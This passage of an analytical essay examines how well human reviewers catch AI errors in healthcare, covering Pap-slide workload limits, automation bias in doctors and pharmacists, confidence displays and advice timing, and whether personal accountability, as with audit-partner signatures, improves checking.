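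Hologic tested the system's accuracy on 1,994 slides at four US laboratories. At each laboratory, three teams, each with a cytotechnologist and a pathologist, read the same slides by microscope and later with Genius. A panel of other specialists decided the correct answers. The teams identified 81.5% of high-grade abnormalities and cancers with Genius, compared with 74.0% by microscope, but they also raised more false alarms. They detected 66.7% of cancers with either method. At one laboratory, detection of high-grade abnormalities and cancers was lower with Genius, at 77.5%, than by microscope, at 87.4%.

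Those results support using Genius, but they don't establish how many cases a person can safely read in a day. For that, the FDA relied on timing data from the 12 cytotechnologists in the study, whose median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case. The FDA compared each person's median time with their sensitivity, the share of abnormal slides they flagged, and their specificity, the share of normal slides they called normal. Reading time explained only 0.3% of the variation in sensitivity and 18% of the variation in specificity. The FDA concluded that the data did not indicate that review time affected accuracy.

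That conclusion fairly describes these 12 people, but the study compared different readers, each working at their own speed. One reader may be quick because of long practice and another slow because of uncertainty, so fast and slow readers can be equally accurate even if each would do worse when rushed. The slowest of the 12 flagged 98% of abnormal slides but also more than a quarter of the normal ones. Researchers have to follow the same people at different workloads, as the PA Labs study did, to learn how speeding up affects accuracy.

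The working conditions also differed from those of a day at the limit. The cytotechnologists had other duties, and their review periods varied in length. Each read about 500 cases with Genius during the whole study, or two and a half days' work at 200 a day. So we can't tell from the timing data whether accuracy falls in the eighth hour, or after months at that pace.

The slides were also unusual in that 31 to 39% of them were abnormal, compared with about 10% at PA Labs when its readers worked at their usual pace. A reader who finds something on every third slide may stay more alert than one who finds something on every tenth. Finally, the FDA's timing analysis only measured whether readers flagged abnormal slides of any grade, not whether faster readers were more likely to mistake a high-grade abnormality for a mild one.

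None of this proves that 200 a day is unsafe. For a typical case, most of the readers needed less than the 144 seconds that the limit allows, and Genius may well make the search easier. But 12 readers may be too few to detect a real effect of speed. The FDA leaves supervisors responsible for setting lower limits based on each reader's performance, but if Bredt's 2010 estimate still holds, most supervisors will choose the maximum.

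### New York's proposed change

States can set stricter limits than the federal one. California's was 80 slides a day when Paxton wrote in 2010. New York also limits Pap and other gynecologic slides to 80, but a laboratory director there can raise this to 96 for an experienced and accurate reader who does only that work.

In August 2026 the state proposed raising its limit to 100 slides for everyone and removing the director's exception. The proposed text, in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), would require a reader to spend eight hours examining slides to reach 100. The current wording requires an eight-hour workday, although the state's guidance already excludes breaks and other duties from the calculation. Someone who spends six and a half hours of a shift examining slides can currently read up to 65 slides and could read up to 81 under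 the proposal.

Laboratories would still have to reassess each reader every six months, and every three months during the first year with a semi-automated device. But the proposal would remove a useful safeguard. A reader can now read more than 80 slides only if the director has reviewed that person's accuracy, approved the increase in writing and notified the state. Under the proposal, a director could set the limit at 100 without asking for an exception.

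## How often do reviewers catch an AI's mistakes?

Capping the number of Pap slides a person reads gives them time to examine each one, but people with plenty of time still miss things. In recent experiments, reviewers caught from about a third to more than four-fifths of an AI's mistakes. They seem to do best when they can quickly compare the output with something reliable, such as a photograph of the correct pill.

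The share of wrong outputs they catch is the detection rate, d. If V outputs arrive and the AI gets a fraction e of them wrong, then

errors released = V × e × (1 − d)

Suppose 2% of the 400 drafts in the doctor's daily queue are wrong, and the doctor catches 60% of those. Eight wrong drafts arrive each day, and an average of 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 get through.

### Why a better AI can make its reviewer worse

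Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias and partly because people find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely turns up. AHRQ warns that clinicians may grow less alert when a model is seldom wrong and so miss its few errors, an effect called vigilance decrement. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists three explanations for fading vigilance: the task overloads people, it is so repetitive that they stop thinking about it, or they get tired. A more accurate AI could well make the task more repetitive, because almost every draft should be approved.

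So d may fall when e does. If the hospital buys a tool that is wrong only 1% of the time, and the doctor, who now sees fewer errors, catches only 40% of them, then 400 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 2.4 errors are released a day, still fewer than the earlier 3.2. Detection would have to fall to 20% to cancel out the better tool's benefit. If the tool were wrong less than 0.8% of the time, fewer errors would get through than before even if the doctor approved every draft unread.

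When a reviewer is excellent, even a modest drop in their detection rate can outweigh the benefit of a better tool. A doctor who catches 95% of the errors in the original queue releases 0.4 a day. If the AI's error rate halves but the doctor's detection rate falls to 80%, that number doubles to 0.8. For a fixed number of drafts, fewer errors are released only if the AI's error rate falls by a larger factor than the reviewer's miss rate rises. A hospital may also give a better tool more work. At 800 drafts a day, the tool with a 1% error rate and the doctor who catches 40% would release 4.8 errors, more than were released with the old tool.

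Hospitals will find the AI's error rate, e, hard to measure. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations, which produced 565 notes. Repeated searches turned up 13,678 possible errors. The researchers discarded the unimportant ones and told two AI models to refute as many of the remaining 5,898 as they defensibly could. That left 618. Depending on the standard applied, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure. A vendor's error rate therefore means little unless the buyer knows what the vendor counted as an error.

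### What doctors miss

The experiment most like the Stanford inbox suggests a low detection rate. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of these four, and each was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. Only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. At this detection rate, the doctor with 400 drafts, 2% of them wrong, would release more than five wrong ones a day.

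Doctors can also make mistakes when an AI only advises them and they write the answer themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

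Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnosis, the evidence given for and against it, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some wrong advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the errors did no harm in the other three, scores in the affected cases fell by about 28 points. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so it matters little that ChatGPT-4o is now an old model. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage without preventing it.

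Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's mistakes than inexperienced ones, but still often miss them. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The product was simulated, so these results describe how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from an AI, and can't be applied to any tool in use.

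Reviewers can be better at correcting an AI than at correcting a colleague. Many breast screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers' decisions after a first reading by an AI and after one by a colleague. The second reader's odds of correcting a wrong first reading were roughly twice as high when it came from the AI. But final accuracy was lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

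### Errors in notes and reports

People edit a draft less when it reads well. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied summaries of 100 hospital admissions in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*. Residents edited AI drafts less than drafts by physicians, and attendings then judged the results. The AI-drafted summaries were at least as complete and concise as the physician-drafted ones, and overall quality scores were similar, but the AI-drafted summaries contained more invented content. The residents had looked at these drafts and left the inventions in, though the study's artificial time limits may have contributed.

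NYU Langone Health, the New York hospital system where the study took place, has since linked every fact in an AI-drafted summary to the clinical note it came from, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. That should help reviewers catch invented facts, since they can check a suspicious sentence against its source, but it can't help them notice facts the summary leaves out, which have no links.

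Reviewers have done much better with older dictation software. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers can often spot a misheard word because it makes the sentence nonsensical, whereas a language model's inventions usually make sense. The paper also cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, editing 96 notes would take up all of a doctor's 432 usable minutes in a day.

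Radiologists who look for errors also find most of them. For *RadMatch* (2026), four board-certified radiologists marked errors in radiology reports, some of which contained planted mistakes, and two of them read each report. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted mistakes, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. So they seem to have missed a larger share when there were more to find. They rarely raised false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of reports with no planted mistakes.

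The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they logged to be insignificant. A detection rate that counts all errors equally can therefore overstate or understate how much protection a reviewer provides, depending on whether the errors they miss are the dangerous ones.

### The pill-checking trials

The most detailed evidence on how an AI's display affects its reviewer comes from pharmacists' final check of filled prescriptions. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 US pharmacists did this check on a computer, comparing a photograph of a filled bottle with a reference picture of the right drug and then accepting or rejecting the bottle. Each did this 100 times alone and 100 times with advice from an image-recognition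 AI, with the order of the two blocks randomised.

Half the pharmacists saw only "black-box" advice, four boxes showing whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and scoring matched. The other half also saw the AI's uncertainty as a histogram, which showed the spread of probabilities from the 50 predictions it had made for each photograph. A green peak meant the predictions agreed, and a flat, multicoloured spread meant they didn't.

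The AI normally identifies 98.46% of pills correctly, so it would make only one or two mistakes in 100 ordinary photographs. The researchers therefore chose many photographs that it had got wrong, and in the trial its advice was wrong 18 times in 100. Its reported accuracy was 79%, because three more times it misidentified the pill but still rightly advised rejecting the bottle. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

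| Situation | Trials out of 100 | No AI | Black-box | With histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI approves the right drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI rejects the wrong drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI rejects the right drug | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| AI approves the wrong drug | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| All trials | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The "No AI" figures are the pharmacists' unaided results for right and wrong drugs in general, from a different set of photographs. Across both kinds of bad advice, pharmacists overruled about 81% with the black-box display and 86% with the histogram, which is far better than the doctors did with the patient messages. The pharmacists had the reference picture in front of them, and they averaged between five and nine seconds per decision with the AI's help.

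There is little evidence about the AI's most dangerous mistake, approving the wrong drug. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so each group made 30 decisions about them. The figures of 76.7% and 83.3% represent 23 and 25 correct decisions. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protects patients against this kind of bad advice, but a difference of two decisions is too small to establish that. There were also too few cases to show that black-box advice made pharmacists perform worse than they did alone.

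The histogram's clearer effect was to make pharmacists more cautious. They rejected 5.9% of the drugs that the AI rightly approved, compared with 0.8% with the black-box display. They also caught more of the wrong drugs that the AI flagged. Whether the added caution is worthwhile depends on how common wrong drugs are. The average US community pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week. If 1% of the bottles held the wrong drug and the AI's advice was always right, the trial's rates would mean about 60 more needless rejections a week with the histogram, and one more wrong drug caught every two weeks. Lester and colleagues think the extra checks are worth doing. They surely are for a dangerous drug, but a pharmacy like the CVS store in Canton would struggle to do them.

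### Confidence displays and explanations

Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, had the same 30 pharmacists rate their trust in the AI after every bottle, once the screen had shown them whether they were right. Those who saw the histogram ended up trusting the AI more. Trust fell more after a mistake than it rose after a success. That may keep a reviewer alert in a trial where almost one piece of advice in five is wrong. But in a pharmacy where the AI is nearly always right and nobody points out its mistakes, a reviewer has little reason to trust it less.

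Eye-tracking data may explain why the pharmacists did fairly well. Tsai and colleagues found that the pharmacists directed 19 to 26% of their fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) at the AI's displays, but still looked at the photograph of the filled bottle as often as they did without help. They looked longer at the original pictures when the advice was wrong, which suggests they noticed a conflict. The histogram also lengthened looking time, which is hard to reconcile with Lester and colleagues' finding, from the same 30 people, that pharmacists with the histogram decided faster than those without it.

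A confidence signal may work better if it doesn't come from the AI under review. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

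The traffic light acted as a second opinion that showed the doctor where to look. It would be least useful where all the models make the same mistake. Errors planted by researchers may also be easier for other models to spot than errors a model makes on its own. Because the physicians got the test result and the traffic light together, the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

Explanations have a weaker record. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the reasons for an AI's decision doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, which is when they most want an explanation. Some explanations argue for an answer, while others make it easier to check. A fluent paragraph on why a nodule looks malignant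 may persuade a doctor even if it is wrong, whereas a link to the relevant sentence in the chart lets the doctor check the claim.

### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

Another way to limit automation bias is to have reviewers decide before they see what the AI recommends. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 pharmacists with the same kind of pill-checking task. In one block of 100 bottles, the AI's advice was on screen from the start. In another, the pharmacist decided first, and the advice appeared only if the AI disagreed, with a prompt to confirm or change the decision. In a third, the pharmacists worked alone.

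The study measured the pharmacists' trust in the AI, not how many errors they caught. On a 100-point scale, trust changed by about 16 points after the AI objected to a decision, by six when the advice was visible from the start, and by three when the AI agreed and nothing appeared. By the paper's counts, the AI objected 1,031 times in the trials analysed, and roughly four out of five of those objections were mistaken, largely because the researchers had again selected photographs that were difficult for the AI. A tool that was right 98% of the time would object much less often.

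The same counts hint that pharmacists may catch more of the AI's mistakes if they decide before seeing its advice. When the AI was wrong, pharmacists who hadn't yet seen its advice made the right decision 94% of the time. In the earlier trial, pharmacists who saw wrong advice first were right 81 to 86% of the time. These were different people, though, and some pharmacists who were right at first may have changed their answer after seeing the AI's advice.

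Other experiments on timing conflict. Kim and colleagues cite one by Yin and colleagues, in which physicians diagnosed more accurately when the AI's advice came after their own diagnosis, and one by Fogliato and colleagues, in which veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first. The radiologists who had already decided rarely changed their minds. A reviewer who decides first is less likely to abandon a right answer because of bad advice, but also less likely to let good advice correct a wrong one. Deciding first therefore suits reviewers who are usually right without help, and it uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

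A third option is to withhold the AI's answer and show only an explanation. Lester and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina that tested three approaches: giving people a recommendation and an explanation before they decided, giving them both after they decided, and giving them only an explanation. All three made people more accurate, but only the last also helped them learn.

Time pressure probably makes detection worse, though none of these trials compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. AHRQ notes that people rely too much on automation particularly when they are overloaded or short of time, which is when hospitals most want AI help. The three readers at PA Labs skipped full searches when they sped up. But having more time does not guarantee that reviewers catch mistakes. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, compared with 65 seconds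 per draft for the doctor with 400 drafts, and the wrong advice still misled many of them.

### When a person and an AI together beat both

Having a doctor review an AI's work often doesn't produce better results than either would achieve alone. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI didn't outperform the AI alone or whichever of the two did better alone. One reason is that reviewers also reject good advice. Many people override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested physicians with and without GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that access to the model didn't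 significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

The pill-checking trial is an exception. Pharmacists with AI help made 93 to 94% of decisions correctly, compared with 91.3% for pharmacists alone and 82% for the AI's advice. Pharmacists working alone let through nearly a fifth of the wrong drugs, while the AI missed 2 of 24. But the AI also rejected 21% of the right drugs, compared with about 5% for pharmacists alone. Pharmacists could usually tell which warnings to ignore because they could check the pills against the reference picture in a few seconds.

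Those conditions don't hold for much of what doctors sign. A doctor checking a discharge summary has no correct version to compare it with. The pharmacists were also better than the AI they were reviewing, because the researchers had deliberately chosen photographs that were hard for it. Experiments tend to find that pairing people with AI helps when the people are better than the AI. In normal use, the AI is accurate enough that a pharmacist's corrections might do more harm than good.

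Having a person and an AI work independently is another way to benefit from their different mistakes. In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening trial described in the study of second readers, an AI replaced one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, and the remaining radiologist gave their own opinion instead of approving the AI's. Cancer detection held steady with half as many human readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements.

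### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers need much the same skill as the people who used to do the work, and they may lose it. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who comes to rely on AI and gradually becomes less confident or proficient without it. Medical Economics reports that this has already happened to endoscopists who used AI in colonoscopies. Regaining lost skill takes retraining, whereas vigilance may return after a break or an alarming mistake. In a hospital, d could fall over several years while the reviewers, the tool and the workload look unchanged. Doctors who train with AI from the beginning may never acquire the skill, so a before-and-after comparison would find no loss.

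### Laboratory tasks and real queues

Errors were common in most of these experiments, appearing in 22% of the patient messages, half of the diagnostic recommendations, and 30% of the mammogram suggestions shown after the radiologists had learned to trust them. Researchers need frequent errors because if only one draft in 50 were wrong, a doctor would have to review 1,000 drafts to see 20 wrong ones. If vigilance fades when errors are rare, reviewers will do worse in a real queue than in the laboratory.

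Other differences could help real reviewers. A doctor may know the patient and remember that she stopped taking the drug mentioned in the draft. A mistake the doctor misses could also hurt the patient, which isn't a risk in a simulation. And researchers may plant subtler or more serious mistakes than an AI usually makes. A laboratory detection rate therefore can't be used unadjusted in the formula for a hospital's queue, and we don't know whether it would be too high or too low.

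Evidence from real-world use mostly describes what reviewers do with AI drafts. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that physicians used AI-generated text in their final notes for 57% of 384 hospital discharges. For the other discharges, they may have read the draft and rejected it, or never opened it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who used AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% corrected a tenth or less. The survey doesn't show whether the GPs who corrected very little had accurate scribes or weren't reading carefully.

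Asking reviewers to report errors has the same problem. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of them for omissions, inventions and other errors. A physician who overlooked an invented symptom when reading a note would probably have left it out of the rating too. To estimate d, a hospital needs either to have someone else look for what the reviewer missed, as laboratories do when they rescreen Pap slides, or to plant known mistakes (seeded errors) and count how many the reviewer catches.

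## Does personal accountability make reviewers more careful?

There is evidence that accountability can make people check a machine more carefully if they have time to spare and some way to tell right from wrong. This partly supports the deterrence argument for putting a signer's licence, money or job at stake, which is that people who will have to answer for an error have a reason to look for it. The argument implies that the detection rate should rise with what the signer stands to lose. But if a reviewer has already run out of time, a heavier penalty can't add any checking, though it can change other behaviour.

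### Effort, penalties and time

Suppose a reviewer spends t minutes on each draft and catches a share d(t) of the wrong ones, which rises with t. A fraction e of the drafts are wrong, and each minute of checking costs the reviewer w in effort. P is the penalty they expect for each error they release, meaning the chance that someone traces the error to them multiplied by what the punishment would cost them. The expected cost of each draft to the reviewer is then

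e × (1 − d(t)) × P + w × t

A reviewer who wants to minimize both effort and expected penalties reads until another minute would take more effort than it saves in expected penalties. Suppose each minute catches half of the errors that earlier minutes missed, so that one minute catches 50% of wrong drafts, two catch 75% and three catch 87.5%. Once the penalty is large enough to prompt any reading, each doubling of it makes one more minute per draft worthwhile.

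But the reviewer can't spend more than C/V minutes on each draft. The doctor with 432 minutes has three minutes per draft if there are 144 drafts, and 65 seconds if there are 400. Suppose the doctor with 144 drafts reads each for one minute. Doubling the penalty would raise this to two minutes, and doubling it again would raise it to three. A third doubling would have no effect, because the doctor has no more time. With 400 drafts, the doctor would catch at most about 53% of the errors, whatever the penalty.

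Beyond that point, the doctor can respond to a larger penalty by refusing some drafts or referring more of them to specialists, which lengthens the specialists' queues. They can also sign without checking, or leave the job, which gives the remaining doctors more drafts each. Working through the evening would add time, but tired reviewers check less well. A penalty can still redirect effort if it is larger for some errors than for others. For example, if the penalty for missing a dangerous drug interaction is much larger than the penalty for missing a clumsy sentence, the doctor has reason to spend most of the available time on medication. Raising every penalty in the same proportion wouldn't have this effect.

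Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a related choice, between accepting an AI's answer and working out one's own. A person gains γ for a right decision, loses β for a wrong one, and pays λ in effort to work independently. If P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, someone who cares only about these payoffs accepts the AI's answer when

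P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose the effort of checking subtracts 2 points and γ + β is 20. Someone who would be right 90% of the time then accepts the answer of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time. Doubling the stakes to 40 raises that threshold to 85%. Higher stakes therefore reduce over-reliance, but they don't eliminate it as long as checking takes effort, even though the person in this model isn't careless and knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

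### Experiments with automated aids

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested how accountability affected people who monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid. Participants who had to account for their overall performance or their accuracy showed less automation bias. They missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to flag, and they followed its advice less often when better information contradicted it.

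Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, an earlier study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on how well they flew simulated flights. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Licensed doctors are probably more like these pilots than like laboratory volunteers, because they already expect to answer for their work.

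In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. This is encouraging because extra care matters most when an aid is unreliable. But *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation. Wilkins notes that the researcher was present as an authority figure in earlier experiments, and that nobody knew how long the effect lasted. The effect may therefore not hold for a doctor who works through an inbox for years, usually with nobody watching.

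Recent experiments with AI have mostly used money instead of blame. Shaw and Nave gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI chat that was wrong on some of them. About half the participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the AI and it was wrong, they rejected its advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither payment nor feedback. That is a large improvement, but they still accepted most of the bad advice. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback, and a doctor who approves a wrong draft may never find out that it was wrong.

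In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut the share of right answers from 51.9% to 38.9% when the AI was available. Part of that fall may come from unanswered puzzles, which counted as wrong. Neither experiment combined the payments with the time limit. Combining them would test the penalty model's main prediction, that incentives lose their effect when time runs out.

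Holstein and colleagues found that a badly designed incentive can lead people to only appear to check an AI's answers. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted pictures with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the picture themselves and got it right. The second group openly accepted the AI's answer 13% of the time, compared with 51% in the first group. But 45% of the time, they chose to solve the picture themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway, compared with 17% in the first group. Some must have agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the bonus.

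A third group got a 6-pence bonus only on pictures where the AI had low confidence. Their accuracy was 65.3%, against 64.3% with the flat reward and 63.2% with the bonus on every picture. Holstein and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant, but each is about a tenth of a standard deviation, and with 60 people in a group, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The change in behaviour was much larger and more convincing. If a hospital rewards doctors for recording an independent check, they will probably record more checks, but they may not do more.

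None of this evidence shows how people react to the threat of losing a licence. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment due to run until December 2027, comes closer. It varies whether people are accountable for an AI's errors when they use it to forecast product demand.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguished between accountability for the outcome of a decision, as when a doctor faces discipline because a patient came to harm, and accountability for the process, as when a doctor must show which lab values they compared with a draft. They found that accountability helps most when people know before they decide that they will have to justify themselves, and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who find out afterwards tend to defend what they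 have already done.

The better kind of accountability depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, found that people judged better when they answered for the process rather than for the outcome in fairly simple tasks, where each clue counts separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found no benefit in either kind of task, and having to justify a judgement only made people less confident in it.

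Asking doctors to account for their method may help when they review a draft about cholesterol, where they can compare one number at a time, but there is less reason to expect it to help with a difficult diagnosis. Negligence law also judges conduct, but patients usually sue only after something has gone wrong. A doctor who approves drafts without reading them may therefore go unpunished for years, while a more careful colleague faces a claim over a single unlucky case.

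### Audit partners' signatures

Company audits offer a test outside the laboratory. An accounting firm checks a company's accounts under the direction of an engagement partner. Several countries have required these partners to sign audit reports personally instead of signing only the firm's name. Researchers can't observe audit quality directly, so they rely on indirect signs, such as whether the company later has to correct its accounts.

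Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK companies before and after the country's signature rule with similar US companies and with companies in other European countries. Their results generally pointed to better audits, and fees also rose. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that analysts were better informed about UK companies after the change, partly because audits had improved.

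Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report* quotes Carcello and Li as saying that more accountable partners may have their teams do more work. The higher fees fit that explanation. An audit firm can add staff hours and charge for them, so these partners could respond to higher stakes by checking more, which the doctor with 400 drafts can't do.

However, the UK rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Comparing UK companies with foreign ones accounts for worldwide trends but not for other changes specific to Britain. The Netherlands also introduced personal signatures. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay and colleagues, 2014) compared Dutch companies with UK companies, which did not adopt the rule at the same time, and found no substantial change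 in audit quality in the Netherlands.

US results depend heavily on what researchers compare. Since 31 January 2017, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of public companies, has required firms to name the lead partner on a public form. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019) found in *Audit partner identification and characteristics* that audit quality and fees rose in the first year and that audits finished sooner.

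Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) tested in *What's in a Name?* whether the rule had caused such changes. They used two comparison groups: companies that had already named their partner at shareholder meetings, and companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule began. After subtracting the changes in these groups, they found no significant effect on eight of nine measures of quality. The exception was that companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner, relative to good news. Audit fees rose by about 4% compared with the companies that had already named partners, but not significantly compared with the other group. Chan Li also co-wrote the more favourable UK study.

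Cunningham and colleagues report that any effect on the eight other measures was no larger than a third of a standard deviation, which leaves room for a modest improvement. They studied only the first few months of the rule. US partners still sign the firm's name, and their own names may appear on the form up to 35 days after the audit report, so the US evidence is about the effect of naming partners rather than having them sign in their own names.

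US partners also already had a lot to lose because they faced more lawsuits and closer oversight than auditors elsewhere. Publishing partners' names adds little to the penalty if nobody uses the information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) cites early research that found no significant market reaction to the forms. A hospital may likewise see little change if it adds another signature to the work of doctors whose licences are already at stake.

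### How signers protect themselves

Naming partners did seem to change one kind of decision. Auditors can add a "going concern" warning to their report if they doubt that a company will survive. Abbott, Boland and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting*, found that auditors issued more of these warnings after the US rule, including more false alarms. After a false alarm, banks may refuse to lend to the company, which can hasten its bankruptcy. But auditors are more likely to be blamed for failing to warn about a company that goes under than for a false alarm.

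Doctors do something similar when they practise defensive medicine, ordering tests or referrals mainly to protect themselves from blame. A biopsy of the thyroid nodule that the endocrinologist judged benign could be an example, and the patient would bear the risk and discomfort.

Liability can also push a reviewer to agree with an AI they think is wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a doctor faces a penalty of P for wrongly following the AI and 3P for wrongly overriding it. If q is the chance that the AI is wrong, the expected penalty is q × P for following it and (1 − q) × 3P for overriding it. Overriding has the lower expected penalty only if q is above 75%, so a doctor who is 70% sure that the AI is wrong would still reduce their expected penalty by following it. Doubling both penalties wouldn't change this, because the bias comes from the ratio between them.

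Concealment is harder to measure. A doctor who realises a week later that they approved a wrong draft can report it or keep quiet. A report helps the hospital find similar errors and could show where its AI tool is weak, but the heavier the penalty, the more the doctor stands to lose by reporting. If doctors report fewer errors as a result, the hospital might mistake the fall for an improvement in safety.

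Personal accountability may also lead employers to assign work badly. Deng, Kim and Ye argue from a theoretical model in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent* that naming audit partners lets other employers see which ones are talented. An audit firm might then assign its partners to clients in ways that hold back their careers and reduce audit quality.

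### Would reviewers still object with nothing to lose?

Despite these drawbacks, removing the personal penalty altogether would give a doctor less reason to refuse when a manager asks for 400 approvals by the end of the day. "I could lose my licence" is a useful reply, but only if it is true. In an overloaded queue, refusal is also the most useful of the remaining responses, because it shows the hospital that there isn't enough time for the work.

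A purely self-interested signer will refuse when the expected penalty for signing unread drafts is worse than the consequences of refusing. Suppose the doctor approves 256 drafts unread each day, 2% of them are wrong, and one wrong draft in 1,000 leads to a complaint. The doctor would release about five errors a day and face roughly one complaint every 200 working days, while refusing would lead to an argument with the manager the same day.

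A higher penalty could shift that balance, but it would also give the doctor more reason to hide mistakes and order needless tests. Making refusal less risky, as safe harbor does for nurses in Texas, encourages objections without those side effects. It still depends on managers having a reason to listen, which the managers who ignored the overloaded signers at Wells Fargo did not have.

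## What do laws require of the person who approves an AI decision?

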